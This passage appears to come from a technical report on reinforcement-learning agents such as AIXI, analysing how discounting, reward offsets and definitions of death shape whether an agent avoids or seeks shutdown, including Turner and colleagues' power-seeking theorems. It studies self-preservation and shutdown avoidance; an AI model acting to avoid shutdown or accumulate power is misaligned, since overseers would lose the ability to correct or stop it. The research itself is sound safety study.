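With R = 10 and an offset of 0.1, the agent leaves if the offer comes before step 100 and stays if it comes later. At step 100 the options tie. Only the agent's age differs between these cases.

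A single formula covers all these types of discounting. Hutter calls Γₜ/γₜ the quasi-horizon: the weight of everything from step t onwards, measured in units of the present step's weight. The threshold is always

R/(quasi-horizon − 1)

The quasi-horizon is 1/(1 − γ) for geometric discounting, m − t + 1 for a fixed lifetime and t + 1 for quadratic discounting. The table gives the thresholds for R = 10 under these and two other discount functions, one from Leike and one from Hutter. The figures for the last two are approximate.

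| Discounting | Weight of step t | Threshold at step 10 | At step 100 | At step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime of 1,001 steps | 1 up to step 1,001, then 0 | 0.0101 | 0.0111 | 10 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.99 | 0.99ᵗ | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.101 |
| Subgeometric (Leike) | e^(−√t)/√t | 1.7 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| Quadratic (Hutter) | 1/(t(t + 1)) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Near-harmonic (Hutter) | 1/(t (ln t)²) | 0.44 | 0.022 | 0.0014 |

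In the last three rows, the threshold tends to 0 as the agent ages, so any positive offset will eventually make the agent stay rather than leave for a reward of 10.

Late in life, these agents also resemble agents that maximise average reward. Hutter proves that if the average reward and the discounted value both converge, they converge to the same limit, provided that the weights never increase from one step to the next. With geometric discounting, the discounted value may never converge. Hutter's example is a reward sequence with ever longer runs: one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s and so on. Its average tends to 1/2, and so does its value under quadratic discounting. Under geometric discounting, the value keeps swinging between nearly 0 and nearly 1, because a long enough run fills the whole horizon.

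This difference affects how an agent responds to an offset. If we subtract 0.25 from every reward in Hutter's sequence and let the agent leave at any step for a reward of 0, the average reward for staying is 0.25, so an agent with quadratic discounting stays once it is old enough. For an agent with γ = 0.99 at the start of a run of 500 poor steps, the weighted average reward for staying is about −0.24, so it does better to leave. For an agent with a bounded horizon, a long bad period can matter more than the sign of the long-run average.

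### Does an ageing agent change its mind?

An agent with quadratic discounting that would leave at step 50 and stay at step 150 is still time-consistent by Lattimore and Hutter's definition. They call an agent's discounting time-consistent if, in every environment, the plan that is best at one age remains best at every later age. They allow the agent to use a different list of weights at each age, and prove that its discounting is time-consistent exactly when each list is proportional to the original one over the steps that remain. Quadratic discounting meets this condition because each step's weight is the same at every age. Step 150, for example, always has weight 1/(150 × 151). At step 1, the best plan is already to leave if the offer comes before step 100 and to stay if it comes after.

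An agent can change its plan when its weights depend on how far away a reward is rather than on its date. Suppose an agent always gives the present step and the next 100 steps a weight of 1, and everything later a weight of 0. R is again 10, the offset is 0.2, and the offer will come at step 101. At step 1, the last step that counts is step 101, so the agent plans to leave then, because leaving is worth 10.2 and staying only 0.2. When it reaches step 101, its window extends to step 201 and staying is worth 101 × 0.2 = 20.2, so it stays.

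Geometric discounting is the only time-consistent kind whose weights depend solely on how far away a reward is, a result that Lattimore and Hutter trace to the economist Robert Strotz. An agent with consistent plans and a growing horizon must therefore weight rewards by the time step at which they arrive, as in quadratic discounting. The effect of an offset on such an agent can change over time, so a single test is not enough. The agent would leave if offered 10 at step 50 but refuse the same offer at step 150.

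### Why most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown

Farsighted agents also avoid shutdown in theorems that do not depend on an offset. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) study Markov decision processes with finitely many states, where each state has its own reward. They represent shutdown as a terminal state, which works like Sutton and Barto's absorbing state except that its reward can be any number, not only 0.

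For example, suppose an agent maximising average reward can settle in room A, room B or the shutdown state, and that the three rewards are 1, 2 and 3 in some order. The best policy is to settle in the state with reward 3. Only two of the six possible assignments give that reward to shutdown, so the best policy avoids shutdown in the other four. With 99 rooms and 100 different rewards, the best policy would avoid shutdown in 99% of the assignments.

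To work out what "most" reward functions favour, Turner and colleagues take any reward function, consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states, and count how many of the resulting functions favour each option. Their proof relies on swapping rewards between states. If a reward function makes shutdown best, exchanging the shutdown state's reward with that of another state where the agent could settle makes shutdown no longer best. They prove that average-reward agents tend not to end up in any given state where they could remain for ever. An agent can leave an ordinary state of this kind but not a terminal one, so it can avoid ending up in a terminal state only by never entering it. In Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to one "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of other outcomes available. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including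 many that have nothing to do with the game's score.

This result is related to power, which here means an agent's average ability to achieve a wide range of goals. If every state's reward is drawn at random between 0 and 1, the shutdown state yields 1/2 on average, while a state from which the agent can choose the better of two places to settle yields 2/3. Avoiding shutdown is power-seeking in this sense because it preserves the agent's ability to choose.

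Adding c to every reward in this model changes nothing, because the shutdown state's reward also rises by c. Self-preservation in these theorems comes from the number of options that survival keeps open. In the leave-or-stay example, it came from the offset, which changed the other rewards but left the death reward at 0.

The theorems about where agents settle apply to average reward, the limiting case as γ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues show that an action that strictly seeks power in that limit also does so when γ is close enough to 1. They leave open whether the results about which actions are best also hold for γ near 1. Another of their theorems holds for every γ but requires one set of options to contain an exact copy of another. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) applies this kind of result to a small example with two rooms and a shutdown state, where most reward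 functions favour either room over shutdown at any discount rate.

Later work relaxes the assumption that the agent acts optimally. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, extends the theorems to many other decision procedures. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) applies the same kind of swap to a trained agent in a new situation, under simplifying assumptions. In that setting, shutdown is the best action only if its reward exceeds that of every state the agent could keep returning to.

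How much we can infer from these results about a particular agent depends on how its designer chose the rewards. Counting rearrangements gives each one equal weight, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers are more likely to specify some than others. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* says it takes "a very particular reward function" to encourage shutdown. Such a function is rare among the rearrangements, but a designer can easily produce one by making every reward in life negative and leaving the death reward at 0.

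A single calculation shows both effects. Suppose an average-reward agent can settle in any of n rooms, whose rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and death has a reward of 0. Add an offset c between −1 and 0 to the rooms only. Death is best when every room's reward is negative, which has probability (−c)ⁿ. At an offset of −0.5, this probability is 25% with two rooms and about 0.1% with ten. At −0.9, it is 81% with two rooms, 35% with ten and about 0.003% with a hundred. At −1, no room's reward can be above 0, so death is best with probability 1 for any number of rooms.

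## How does a change of reward range make a universal agent seek or avoid death?

When every reward in life is negative and death counts as 0, an agent does best by dying immediately. Martin and colleagues prove this for AIμ, the ideal agent that knows its true environment μ. They also prove that AIμ avoids certain death when no reward is negative. Neither proof assumes finitely many states or repeated situations, so the results hold even if rewards depend on the whole history. AIμ has nothing to learn, so mistaken beliefs cannot explain a change in its behaviour when the rewards shift.

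### Two definitions of death

Under the first definition, the agent dies at step t if it takes an action and the environment returns no percept. The probability of dying at that step is the semimeasure loss given the preceding history and the action. The interaction cannot resume, because a policy needs a history that ends in a percept before it can choose an action.

This definition can represent any pattern of risk. For example, if the chance of death is 0.1 at the first step, 0.5 at the second and 0 after that, infinitely many semimeasures have these losses. This is because the losses fix only the total probability of the percepts at each step, not how that total is divided among them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* applies the same idea to policies. If the probabilities of an agent's possible actions sum to less than 1, the shortfall is the chance that the agent fails to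 act and ceases to exist.

On the second definition, death is an absorbing state, like the one Sutton and Barto use for the end of an episode. General reinforcement learning uses histories instead of states, so Martin and colleagues define the death state through a death percept, which consists of a fixed observation and a fixed reward. The agent is in the death state if the environment will return this percept at every step from now on, whatever the agent does. The choice of observation does not affect behaviour, but the reward determines how the agent values death relative to life.

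An environment could contain both kinds of death. The percepts might stop, or the agent might enter the absorbing state and keep receiving the death percept.

### Converting one kind of death into the other

Martin and colleagues show that an agent which maximises value treats the two kinds of death alike if the death reward is 0. Starting from any environment μ, they build a second environment μ′ as follows:

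1. Add a death percept with a reward of 0. It must differ from every percept that μ can already return, since otherwise an ordinary event could trigger the death state.
2. Leave the probabilities of all the ordinary percepts unchanged for as long as the agent is alive.
3. Give the death percept the probability that is missing in μ.
4. Once the death percept has occurred, return it at every later step with probability 1.

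The probabilities in μ′ always sum to 1, so μ′ is a probability measure and its percepts never stop. The chance of entering the death state in μ′ equals the chance that the percepts stop in μ.

In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the death percept has the remaining probability of 0.1. Its reward is always 0, so the action's value is still 0.66.

Theorem 5 generalises this: every policy has the same value in μ′ as in μ. To prove it, take any future step k. By then the agent has either received only ordinary percepts or is receiving the death percept, because no ordinary percept can follow a death percept. Its expected reward at step k therefore has two parts:

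(expected reward from histories without a death percept) + (death reward) × (probability of being dead)

The first part is the same in both environments because they give those histories the same probabilities. The second part is 0 because the death reward is 0. Summing over all steps with the discount weights therefore gives the same value for μ′ as for μ.

If the death reward were d, the value in μ′ would be V + d(Γ − L), where Γ − L is the expected discount weight of the time spent dead. In the example, a death reward of 0.5 would raise the value from 0.66 to 0.71, and a death reward of −1 would lower it to 0.56.

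The theorem also depends on the recursive value function. The iterative value function ignores histories that end. In Leike and Hutter's example, one action earns a reward of 1 and then ends the interaction, so its iterative value in μ is 0. In μ′ the history never ends, so the reward counts.

Martin and colleagues conclude that an agent using semimeasures behaves as if its death reward were 0, although that number appears nowhere in its design, and that it can take account of death without explicitly representing it. They add that the agreement between two seemingly different definitions of death should increase our confidence that both capture something fundamental about it. This last conclusion seems weaker than the other two, because the definitions agree only if the death reward is 0, and step 1 of the construction sets it to 0.

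### Why AIμ avoids certain death when no reward is negative

The proofs start from Lemma 6, by which a lethal action, meaning one after which no percept can arrive, has a value of 0. Such an action has a semimeasure loss of 1, so the probabilities of all the percepts sum to 0. None can be negative, so each is 0. The recursive value function multiplies every reward, and the value of everything that follows it, by one of these probabilities, so every term is 0 whatever the rewards are.

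An AIμ whose rewards are bounded and never negative does not take a lethal action (Theorem 7). Martin and colleagues assume that after any history at least one action has a value other than 0. Because no reward is negative, that value must be positive. A lethal action has a value of 0, so it cannot be the best.

Without the assumption, the agent might be indifferent between living and dying. Suppose it will receive a reward of 0 at every step for the rest of its life whatever it does, and one of its actions is lethal. All its actions then have a value of 0, and Leike notes that an optimal agent may break such a tie in any way, even at random, so it may take the lethal action. Martin and colleagues exclude these situations on the grounds that the agent has no interesting decision to make. The designer might still care whether the agent survives. Adding even 0.001 to every reward makes survival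 strictly better, and subtracting 0.001 makes death strictly better.

### Why AIμ seeks certain death when every reward is negative

In the opposite case, where rewards are bounded and all negative, AIμ takes a lethal action if at least one is available (Theorem 8).

That action has a value of 0 by Lemma 6. Any other action has a loss below 1, so a percept arrives with positive probability, and its reward is negative. Later rewards are also negative, so they cannot offset it. Every non-lethal action therefore has a value below 0, as long as the present step has a positive discount weight. If several actions are lethal, they all have a value of 0, and the agent may take any of them.

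The theorem that the agent seeks death requires rewards to be strictly negative, although Martin and colleagues introduce the two theorems by saying "non-positive" and describe the shifted range as [−1,0], which includes 0. Suppose an agent can choose between a lethal action, resting for a reward of 0 at every step, and working for −0.5 at every step. The assumption about non-zero values holds, because working has a negative value. But resting and dying both have a value of 0, so AIμ may rest for ever instead of dying.

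If rewards are never positive, a lethal action is always among the best actions, because death has value 0 and no action can have a higher value. Other actions may tie with it. After a shift from [0,1] to [−1,0], a tie occurs only where the agent can be certain of receiving the maximum reward, now 0, at every step it stays alive. Subtracting slightly more than 1 instead makes every reward negative, which removes the tie.

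### The number that stays at 0

As in the perilous environment, the result reverses between the two theorems because the shift lowers every reward the agent receives while alive but leaves the reward for death at 0. We can see this by applying the shift and the construction of μ′ in both orders. Suppose a safe life yields a reward of 0.3 per step.

| Order of operations | Life, per step | Death, per step | Better option |
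|---|---|---|---|
| Convert μ to μ′, then subtract 1 from every reward | −0.7 | −1 | Life |
| Subtract 1 from every reward, then convert to μ′ | −0.7 | 0 | Death |

In the first row, the death percept already exists when the designer subtracts 1, so its reward falls by 1 along with the others. Because μ′ is a probability measure, Leike's rule applies, and the shift leaves the best policies unchanged. In the second row, the conversion comes after the subtraction and sets the death reward to 0. By Theorem 5, AIμ behaves in the shifted semimeasure environment as it would in the second row.

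Martin and colleagues attribute the change in behaviour purely to the agent's model of its environment being a semimeasure. This is slightly too narrow. If a designer starts with μ′ and subtracts 1 only from the rewards in life, the same reversal occurs, although μ′ is a probability measure. The reversal occurs because the death reward stays fixed while the others move. This is easy to overlook with a semimeasure, which contains no death reward for the designer to see or change.

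The name AIμ can also cause confusion. Leike uses it only for agents in environments that are probability measures, where no action has a loss of 1 and Theorems 7 and 8 never apply. He uses AINU for an agent that is optimal in a semimeasure ν. The difference is only in terminology, since Theorem 5 implies that Leike's AIμ would behave in μ′ exactly as Martin and colleagues' AIμ behaves in μ.

### Reward range as a parameter of self-preservation

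For a universal agent, no outcome is worse than death if rewards lie in [0,1], and no outcome is better than death if they lie in [−1,0]. Martin and colleagues therefore describe the reward range as, in a certain sense, a parameter that sets the agent's drive for self-preservation. They tentatively suggest using it as a safety mechanism.

The two theorems determine the agent's behaviour only when its rewards are all non-negative or all negative. If the original rewards are 0 and 1, Theorem 7 applies to any offset of 0 or more, and Theorem 8 applies to any offset below −1. For offsets in between, one reward is negative and the other is not, and the agent's choice depends on the rewards its environment offers.

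Suppose that AIμ can either take a lethal action or live safely forever. If it lives, it receives a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise at each step, an average of 0.3 per step. An offset of c changes this average to 0.3 + c, while the lethal action is still worth 0.

| Offset | Possible rewards | Average per step in life | Theorem that applies | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.3 | Theorem 7 | Live |
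| −0.2 | −0.2 or 0.8 | 0.1 | Neither | Live |
| −0.3 | −0.3 or 0.7 | 0 | Neither | Tie |
| −0.4 | −0.4 or 0.6 | −0.1 | Neither | Die |
| −1 | −1 or 0 | −0.7 | Neither | Die |
| −1.1 | −1.1 or −0.1 | −0.8 | Theorem 8 | Die |

The agent becomes suicidal at any offset below −0.3. At −0.4, it would still receive a reward of 0.6 in about three steps out of ten, but the losses in the other seven outweigh these gains.

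When some rewards are positive and others negative, the agent's choice can also change during its life. At an offset of −0.2, the agent in the table chooses to live because its expected reward is 0.1 per step. If an accident then permanently lowers its chance of the higher reward from 0.3 to 0.1, its expected reward falls to −0.1 per step, and the lethal action becomes the better choice. No such event can reverse the agent's choice when all rewards are negative or none are.

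If living carries some risk of death, the threshold follows from the formula for c*. An action that kills the agent at the first step has a value of 0 and a lifetime of 0, so it ties with a policy of value V and lifetime L when the offset c equals −V/L. Immediate death is therefore the only best choice when c is below −V/L for every other policy.

For example, we can add a lethal action to the perilous environment, where the safe action gives a reward of 1 and the risky one gives 2 but first carries a 50% chance of death. V/L is 1 if the agent always takes the safe action and 2 if it always takes the risky one. AIμ takes the safe action at offsets above −0.5, the risky one between −0.5 and −2, and the lethal one below −2. As the offset falls, the agent first accepts a risk of death for a higher reward, then chooses certain death.

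### Deaths that are delayed or uncertain

Theorems 7 and 8 apply only to actions that cause certain, immediate death. An agent with no negative rewards may still choose an action that makes its death inevitable one step later. In the earlier example, AIμ can leave for a reward of 10 or stay for a reward of 0 at every step. It leaves, receives the 10 and then dies. This does not contradict Theorem 7, because the percept with the reward of 10 arrives and leaving therefore has a semimeasure loss of 0. The loss of 1 comes at the next step, when the agent can no longer avoid it.

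Theorem 7 also does not rule out an action with a 99% chance of death. If an agent that survives receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, the action is worth 0.01 per step on average, which is better than a safe life that yields 0.005 per step.

An agent whose rewards are all negative may also live for ever, even if it could reach a place where it can die. Suppose that AIμ is three steps from the edge of a cliff, where it could jump to its death. Each step towards the edge gives a reward of −1, and each step spent waiting gives −0.1. With γ = 0.9 and a weight of 1 on the present step, walking to the edge has a total value of −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71, while waiting for ever has a value of −0.1/(1 − 0.9) = −1, so AIμ waits. Theorem 8 does not apply, because no lethal action is available until the agent reaches the edge.

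A lower offset or a longer horizon can change this choice. If the designer subtracts another 1 from every reward, the totals become −5.42 for walking and −11 for waiting, so AIμ walks to the cliff and jumps. It also jumps with the original rewards and a longer horizon (γ = 0.99), where the totals are about −2.97 and −10. So even when all rewards are negative, the size of the offset affects how much negative reward the agent will accept in order to die.

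### Agents that can only approximate the ideal

Martin and colleagues caution that the agents in their theorems are incomputable and that the computable agents people build may behave differently. A result from Wyeth and Hutter suggests one way this could happen. If rewards are non-negative and include 0, an algorithm that can approximate the probabilities of a policy's resulting histories from below can also approximate the policy's value from below. If we negate each reward, the algorithm can approximate the value from above but typically not from below.

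This is because such an algorithm finds the probabilities of percepts gradually. Any probability it has not yet found adds nothing to its estimate of a policy's value, just as death adds nothing. The estimate therefore starts too low and rises if rewards are between 0 and 1, but starts too high and falls if they are between −1 and 0.

If the algorithm stops early, it may not have found any of the percepts that follow a harmless action. It then assigns that action a value of 0, the same as a lethal action. When all rewards are negative, an agent that relies on these estimates may take the harmless action and survive, although the ideal agent would take the lethal one.

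## What does an agent that must learn its environment come to believe about its own death?

Unlike AIμ, which knows from the start which actions are lethal, AIXI has to estimate the danger from experience, and its experience never includes its own death. Martin and colleagues show that an agent in this position grows more confident of its safety each time it survives a risk, even if the risk stays the same.

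AIXI's degree of belief in an environment is that environment's current weight in the mixture ξ. If semimeasure loss means death, an interpretation that Wyeth and Hutter question, then AIXI's estimated chance of death is the semimeasure loss of ξ.

### Safe environments

Martin and colleagues call an environment safe if its semimeasure loss is 0 after every history, and risky otherwise. They prove in Theorem 9 that if the true environment μ is computable and safe, AIXI's estimated chance of death tends to 0 with probability 1, whatever actions it takes.

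The proof uses a bound due to Ray Solomonoff. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) states that, in sequence prediction, the universal mixture's expected squared errors, summed over all time, are less than K(μ) ln 2 plus a constant. This sum can be finite only if the errors tend to 0, so the mixture's probability for each percept approaches the true one. Since the true probabilities sum to 1, the sum of the mixture's probabilities approaches 1 and its loss approaches 0.

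*Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* gives a related bound that indicates how long this takes. It measures error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the predicted one. The expected total error is at most ln(1/w), where w is the starting weight of the true environment. In a safe environment, the divergence at each step is at least as large as the estimated chance of death, so the expected total of these estimates is also at most ln(1/w). For an environment with a complexity of 100 bits, this limit is about 69, so the estimate can exceed 10% on at most 693 steps on average, even over an endless life.

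### What survival shows

Solomonoff normalisation turns every risky environment μ into a safe counterpart, which Martin and colleagues call μ_norm. In the earlier example, it changed the probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 to 2/3 and 1/3.

In that example, whichever percept arrives, μ gave it 0.9 times the probability that the twin did. In general, if the chance of death at a step is q and the agent survives, then

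new ratio of belief in μ to belief in μ_norm = (1 − q) × old ratio

By Theorem 10, the ratio falls whenever the agent survives a real risk and stays the same when there was none. The theorem requires the twin to be among AIXI's candidate environments, which it is if μ is computable.

Suppose an agent considers only two environments, a safe one and an otherwise identical one in which it has a 10% chance of dying at every step, and starts with equal belief in both. After it survives 10 steps, its belief in the risky environment is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 times its belief in the safe one, so its belief in the risky environment is 0.35/1.35, or about 26%.

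| Steps survived | Chance of surviving this long in the risky environment | Belief in the risky environment | Estimated chance of death at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 5% |
| 10 | 35% | 26% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 12% | 11% | 1.1% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |

The more dangerous the risky environment is, the faster the agent's belief in it falls. If the chance of death were 50% per step, that belief would be down to 0.1% after 10 steps.

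Martin and colleagues attribute this to an observation selection effect, a term they take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Only the agent's death could raise its belief in μ relative to the twin, but the agent can learn only from histories in which it survived.

The agent is still reasoning correctly from its starting beliefs. If we put 1,000 agents in each environment, all 1,000 in the safe one and about 349 in the risky one will be alive after 10 steps. The risky environment holds 349 of the 1,349 survivors, or 26%, which matches the probability each survivor assigns to being there. The survivors' beliefs are therefore accurate for the group, but every survivor in the risky environment underestimates its danger.

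Warnings do not help the agent tell μ from its twin. As long as the agent lives, both environments produce the same observations in the same proportions, so a danger sign or the sight of other robots breaking down is equally likely in either. Such observations can change the agent's beliefs about other environments, but every risky environment has its own safe twin.

The starting weights can delay the effect. If the twin is 10 bits more complex than μ, the agent's belief in μ starts out 1,024 times as strong as its belief in the twin. At a 10% risk of death per step, the agent must survive 66 steps before the two beliefs are equally strong, and its chance of surviving that long is about 1 in 1,000. An agent that starts with a strong and correct belief in a danger will therefore usually die before it loses that belief.

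### What "with probability 1" means when survival has probability 0

Theorem 11 states that, in a computable risky environment, AIXI's estimated chance of death also tends to 0 "with μ-probability 1", whatever actions it takes. But if the chance of death is 10% at every step, the chance of surviving n steps is 0.9ⁿ, which tends to 0. The agent therefore has probability 0 of surviving for ever, and its estimate can have a limit only if it does.

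Wyeth and Hutter's construction turns a semimeasure into an ordinary probability measure over finite and infinite histories. Under that measure, the infinite histories in this example have total probability 0. The theorem is therefore true but vacuous if it means that the exceptions among infinite histories have probability 0, because the estimate also tends to 1 in that sense. It is false if it means that the estimate tends to 0 on a set of histories with probability 1.

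The theorem does have content if the danger fades quickly enough. Suppose the chance of death is 10% at the first step and halves at each later one. The agent then has about an 81% chance of living for ever. But the true chance of death at each step also tends to 0, so AIXI's estimate is right in the limit. The same holds wherever the theorem has content under μ, because a risk that does not fade leaves no chance of surviving for ever.

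The proof, however, establishes more than the theorem states. Martin and colleagues compare the predictions of ξ with those of the safe twin and show that the expected sum of squared differences is no larger under μ than under the twin, where it is at most K(μ_norm) ln 2. The agent never dies in the twin, so infinite histories there have probability 1 and the limit is meaningful. If the risk is the same after every history, the twin also gives the correct probabilities for the percepts of an agent that has survived so far. The proof therefore supports the surprising claim for survivors, whose estimates of the chance of death tend towards 0 as they age, although the true chance remains 10%.

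In the two-environment example, the estimated chances of death over an endless life add up to about 0.68, just under the bound of ln 2 (about 0.69), while the true chances add up to 1 every ten steps.

Martin and colleagues restrict Theorem 11 to AIXI because their proof uses AIXI's particular starting weights. But the bound of ln(1/w) applies to other mixtures too, so the same argument should work for any agent that gives the safe twin some starting weight.

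### The cliff

AIXI can become certain that it will survive while still allowing that something could kill it. In an example from Martin and colleagues, an agent stands near a cliff. It can take an action that is always safe and always returns the same percept, or it can jump and certainly die.

If AIXI always takes the safe action, μ has a loss of 0 at every step, so the ratio of belief in μ to belief in the twin never changes. An agent that starts out thinking a cliff is equally likely to be deadly or harmless still thinks so after a million safe steps. It estimates a 0% chance of dying if its next action is safe and a 50% chance if it jumps. It expects to live forever if it keeps taking the safe action, but it does not believe it is immortal, because that would mean expecting to survive any action.

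The example's formula for the twin divides 0 by 0 after a jump, so we have to specify separately what the twin returns there. Any choice will do, because the agent never sees the result.

The second and more important gap is that Martin and colleagues assert that AIXI will never jump, but do not prove it. By Theorem 7, an agent with no negative rewards avoids certain death, but the theorem is about AIμ, which knows that the jump is fatal. Suppose the safe action gives a reward of 0.3 per step, and the agent assigns a 50% probability to the jump leading to a reward of 0.9 per step forever. The jump then has a value of 0.45, so the agent jumps.

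### How an offset changes what the agent learns

Theorems 9 to 11 hold for any action sequence, whatever the rewards, but the rewards affect which actions the agent takes and so which risks it learns about. Martin and colleagues do not combine the theorems with a shift of the reward range. The calculations below are new and are derived from the same definitions.

When all rewards are negative, the agent tries to die but doesn't know which actions will kill it. If its actions give equal rewards and their risks of death are unrelated, its best plan is to take the action with the highest estimated chance of death. Each time it survives, it lowers its estimate for that action, and it switches when another action's estimate is higher.

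If the deadly action is costly to survive, the agent may give up. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the present step has a weight of 1. Resting gives a reward of −1 per step, so resting for ever totals −10. Pressing a button gives −5 if the agent survives. The agent has an 80% belief that the button kills half the time and a 20% belief that it is harmless, so its estimated chance of dying from a press is 40%. If that chance is q, pressing once and then resting for ever has a value of

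(1 − q) × (−5 − 9) = −14(1 − q)

This is better than −10 when q is above 29%. The agent's estimate of q is 40% before the first press, 33% after one failure and 25% after two, so it stops pressing then. If the button really kills half the time, AIμ would keep pressing until it died, but the learner has a 25% chance of surviving both presses and then resting for ever.

A lower offset makes the agent more persistent. If we subtract another 2 from every reward, the threshold falls from 29% to 12%, and the agent presses up to four times. Its chance of surviving all four presses is about 6%.

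An agent with positive rewards can make the opposite mistakes. Suppose a long route is known to be safe and gives a reward of 0.9 per step, while a short route gives 1 per step but may carry a 10% chance of death at each step. With γ = 0.9, the long route has a value of 9. Always taking the short route has a value of 10 if it is safe and about 4.7 if it is not, so the agent takes it only if it thinks the probability that the route is dangerous is below 19%.

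An agent that starts with a 15% belief that the short route is dangerous takes that route. If it is still alive after 10 steps, its belief has fallen to 6% and it estimates a 0.6% chance of death per step, though the true chance may be 10%. An agent that starts at 50% takes the long route. Its belief stays at 50%, even if the short route is harmless, because it never tries the short route.

Adding 1 to every reward lowers the threshold from 19% to 9.5%. The agent that starts at 15% then also takes the long route, so it never learns anything about the short one.

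### Beliefs that come from the reference machine

AIXI's early estimates of danger also depend on the reference computer that sets its starting weights. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* shows that a bad choice of reference computer can make AIXI avoid almost any action indefinitely, even with no evidence that the action is harmful.

The proof takes any computable policy π and a small number ε, and constructs an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture ξ while the agent follows π. After any deviation, the environment gives a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call "hell". A new mixture gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2. Both make the same predictions while the agent follows π, so experience on that path cannot change their relative weights.

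With ε = 0.01, the agent continues to assign hell a probability of about 99%. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, it can expect at most about 0.0099 from deviating from π. It therefore follows π as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. Leike later proved a version of this result for classes of environments that do not contain the mixture, by giving each environment a copy with its own hell.

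A reward of 0 forever has the same value as death, so the construction also works if the environment ends after a deviation from π. AIXI would then treat every deviation as almost certainly fatal and would never find out otherwise.

Subtracting 1 from every reward changes the agent's behaviour in the death version but not in the hell version. Hell now gives −1 per step, and the agent still avoids it. Death still gives 0, which is now the best possible outcome, so the agent deviates from π at the first opportunity unless it expects almost 0 from following π. If it survives, its belief in the fatal environment drops to 0 at once, because survival had probability 0 in that environment.

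Leike and Hutter also construct an indifference prior for an agent with a finite lifetime. Under this prior, the percepts that matter to the agent do not depend on its actions. The agent therefore assigns the same chance of death to every action, so all its policies have the same expected discounted lifetime, and no offset can change how it ranks them.

Leike and Hutter regard the machines behind both priors as unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Requiring that two machines can simulate each other with short programs is not enough to define one. With ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs, and one would still have to choose which machine to measure from.

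More exploration would correct false beliefs about untried actions. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp, which Leike and Hutter mention, adds exploration to Bayesian learning. Its average shortfall from the best possible value tends to 0 whichever machine it uses. To do this, it must sometimes take actions that it expects to be extremely dangerous or to lose it a great deal of reward.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that the problem extends beyond BayesExp. Under an assumption about the environment's rewards, any agent whose value approaches the best possible must "try everything" infinitely often. Every conceivable event, including the agent's own destruction, then either happens eventually or becomes impossible for the agent to bring about.

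## Does a missing percept really mean death?

So far, this report has treated semimeasure loss as a chance of death. There are other ways to treat it, and the choice determines whether an offset can change the agent's behaviour. It can under both the recursive value function and the older iterative one, but not if the designer normalises the probabilities or the agent treats the loss as ignorance and assumes the worst.

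### Counting only the histories that never end

Hutter's original definition of AIXI with an unlimited horizon used the iterative value function. Unlike the recursive value function, it discards all the rewards of any history that ends. Leike and Hutter describe the iterative function as the natural adaptation of minimax search, a standard method for two-player games, and add that it causes problems only because semimeasures allow histories to end early.

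Their earlier example comes from their Proposition 19. The first action gives a reward of 1 and then the sequence ends, while the second gives a tiny reward ε and then zeros for ever. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and ε = 0.01, the recursive values of the two actions are 0.5 and 0.005, and the iterative values are 0 and 0.005. The iterative agent would choose the second action however small ε was, so the reward it gives up can be any number of times larger than the reward it gets.

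Leike and Hutter do not discuss offsets in this example, but their definition determines the effect. Write S for the probability that the history never ends. Then

new iterative value = k · (old iterative value) + cΓS

An offset can still change which policy is best, but it now favours policies that are more likely to survive for ever and gives no advantage to a long life that eventually ends. In Proposition 19, S is 0 for the first action and 1 for the second, so the first is worth 0 at every offset and the second is worth 0.005 + c. Subtracting slightly more than 0.005 from every reward makes the agent choose the first action, which ends the interaction. Under the recursive value function, the agent chooses that action at any offset below 0.99.

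When a history ends, the iterative function discards its penalties as well as its rewards. For the agent three steps from a cliff, the recursive values were −2.71 for walking to the edge and jumping and −1 for waiting forever, so it waited. The iterative value of walking to the edge and jumping is 0, so the agent does that instead, and would do so however large the penalties on the way.

An agent that uses the iterative function can also keep changing its plan. Suppose we subtract 0.6 from both rewards in the perilous environment. The safe action then gives 0.4, and the risky one gives 1.4 but has a 50% chance of death. The iterative value of always playing safe is 0.4. Taking the risk once and then playing safe is worth 0.5 × (0.7 + 0.2) = 0.45, so the agent plans to take the risk once. If it survives, it faces the same choice again, no longer counts the reward it has already received, and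 makes the same plan. It therefore takes the risk at every step, a policy whose iterative value is 0.

Leike and Hutter prefer the recursive value function mainly because it is easier to compute. They decline to debate whether an environment can end, which they call a philosophical question. For example, an action might start a program that tests a mathematical conjecture on 1, 2, 3 and so on. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each number that passes, and the interaction ends at the first failure. If the conjecture first fails at the millionth number, the action's iterative value is 0, while its recursive value with γ = 1/2 is almost exactly 1. Computing the iterative value requires finding out whether the conjecture ever fails, but testing the first few numbers is enough to estimate the recursive value well.

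Leike and Hutter use environments of this kind to prove that, for some reference machines, no algorithm can generate guesses that settle on a nearly optimal policy for iterative AIXI with an unlimited horizon. Such an algorithm does exist for recursive AIXI, and it exists for both versions when the lifetime is fixed.

### Spreading the loss over the other percepts

Solomonoff normalisation removes the loss altogether. Every policy then has the same lifetime, so an offset cannot change the ranking.

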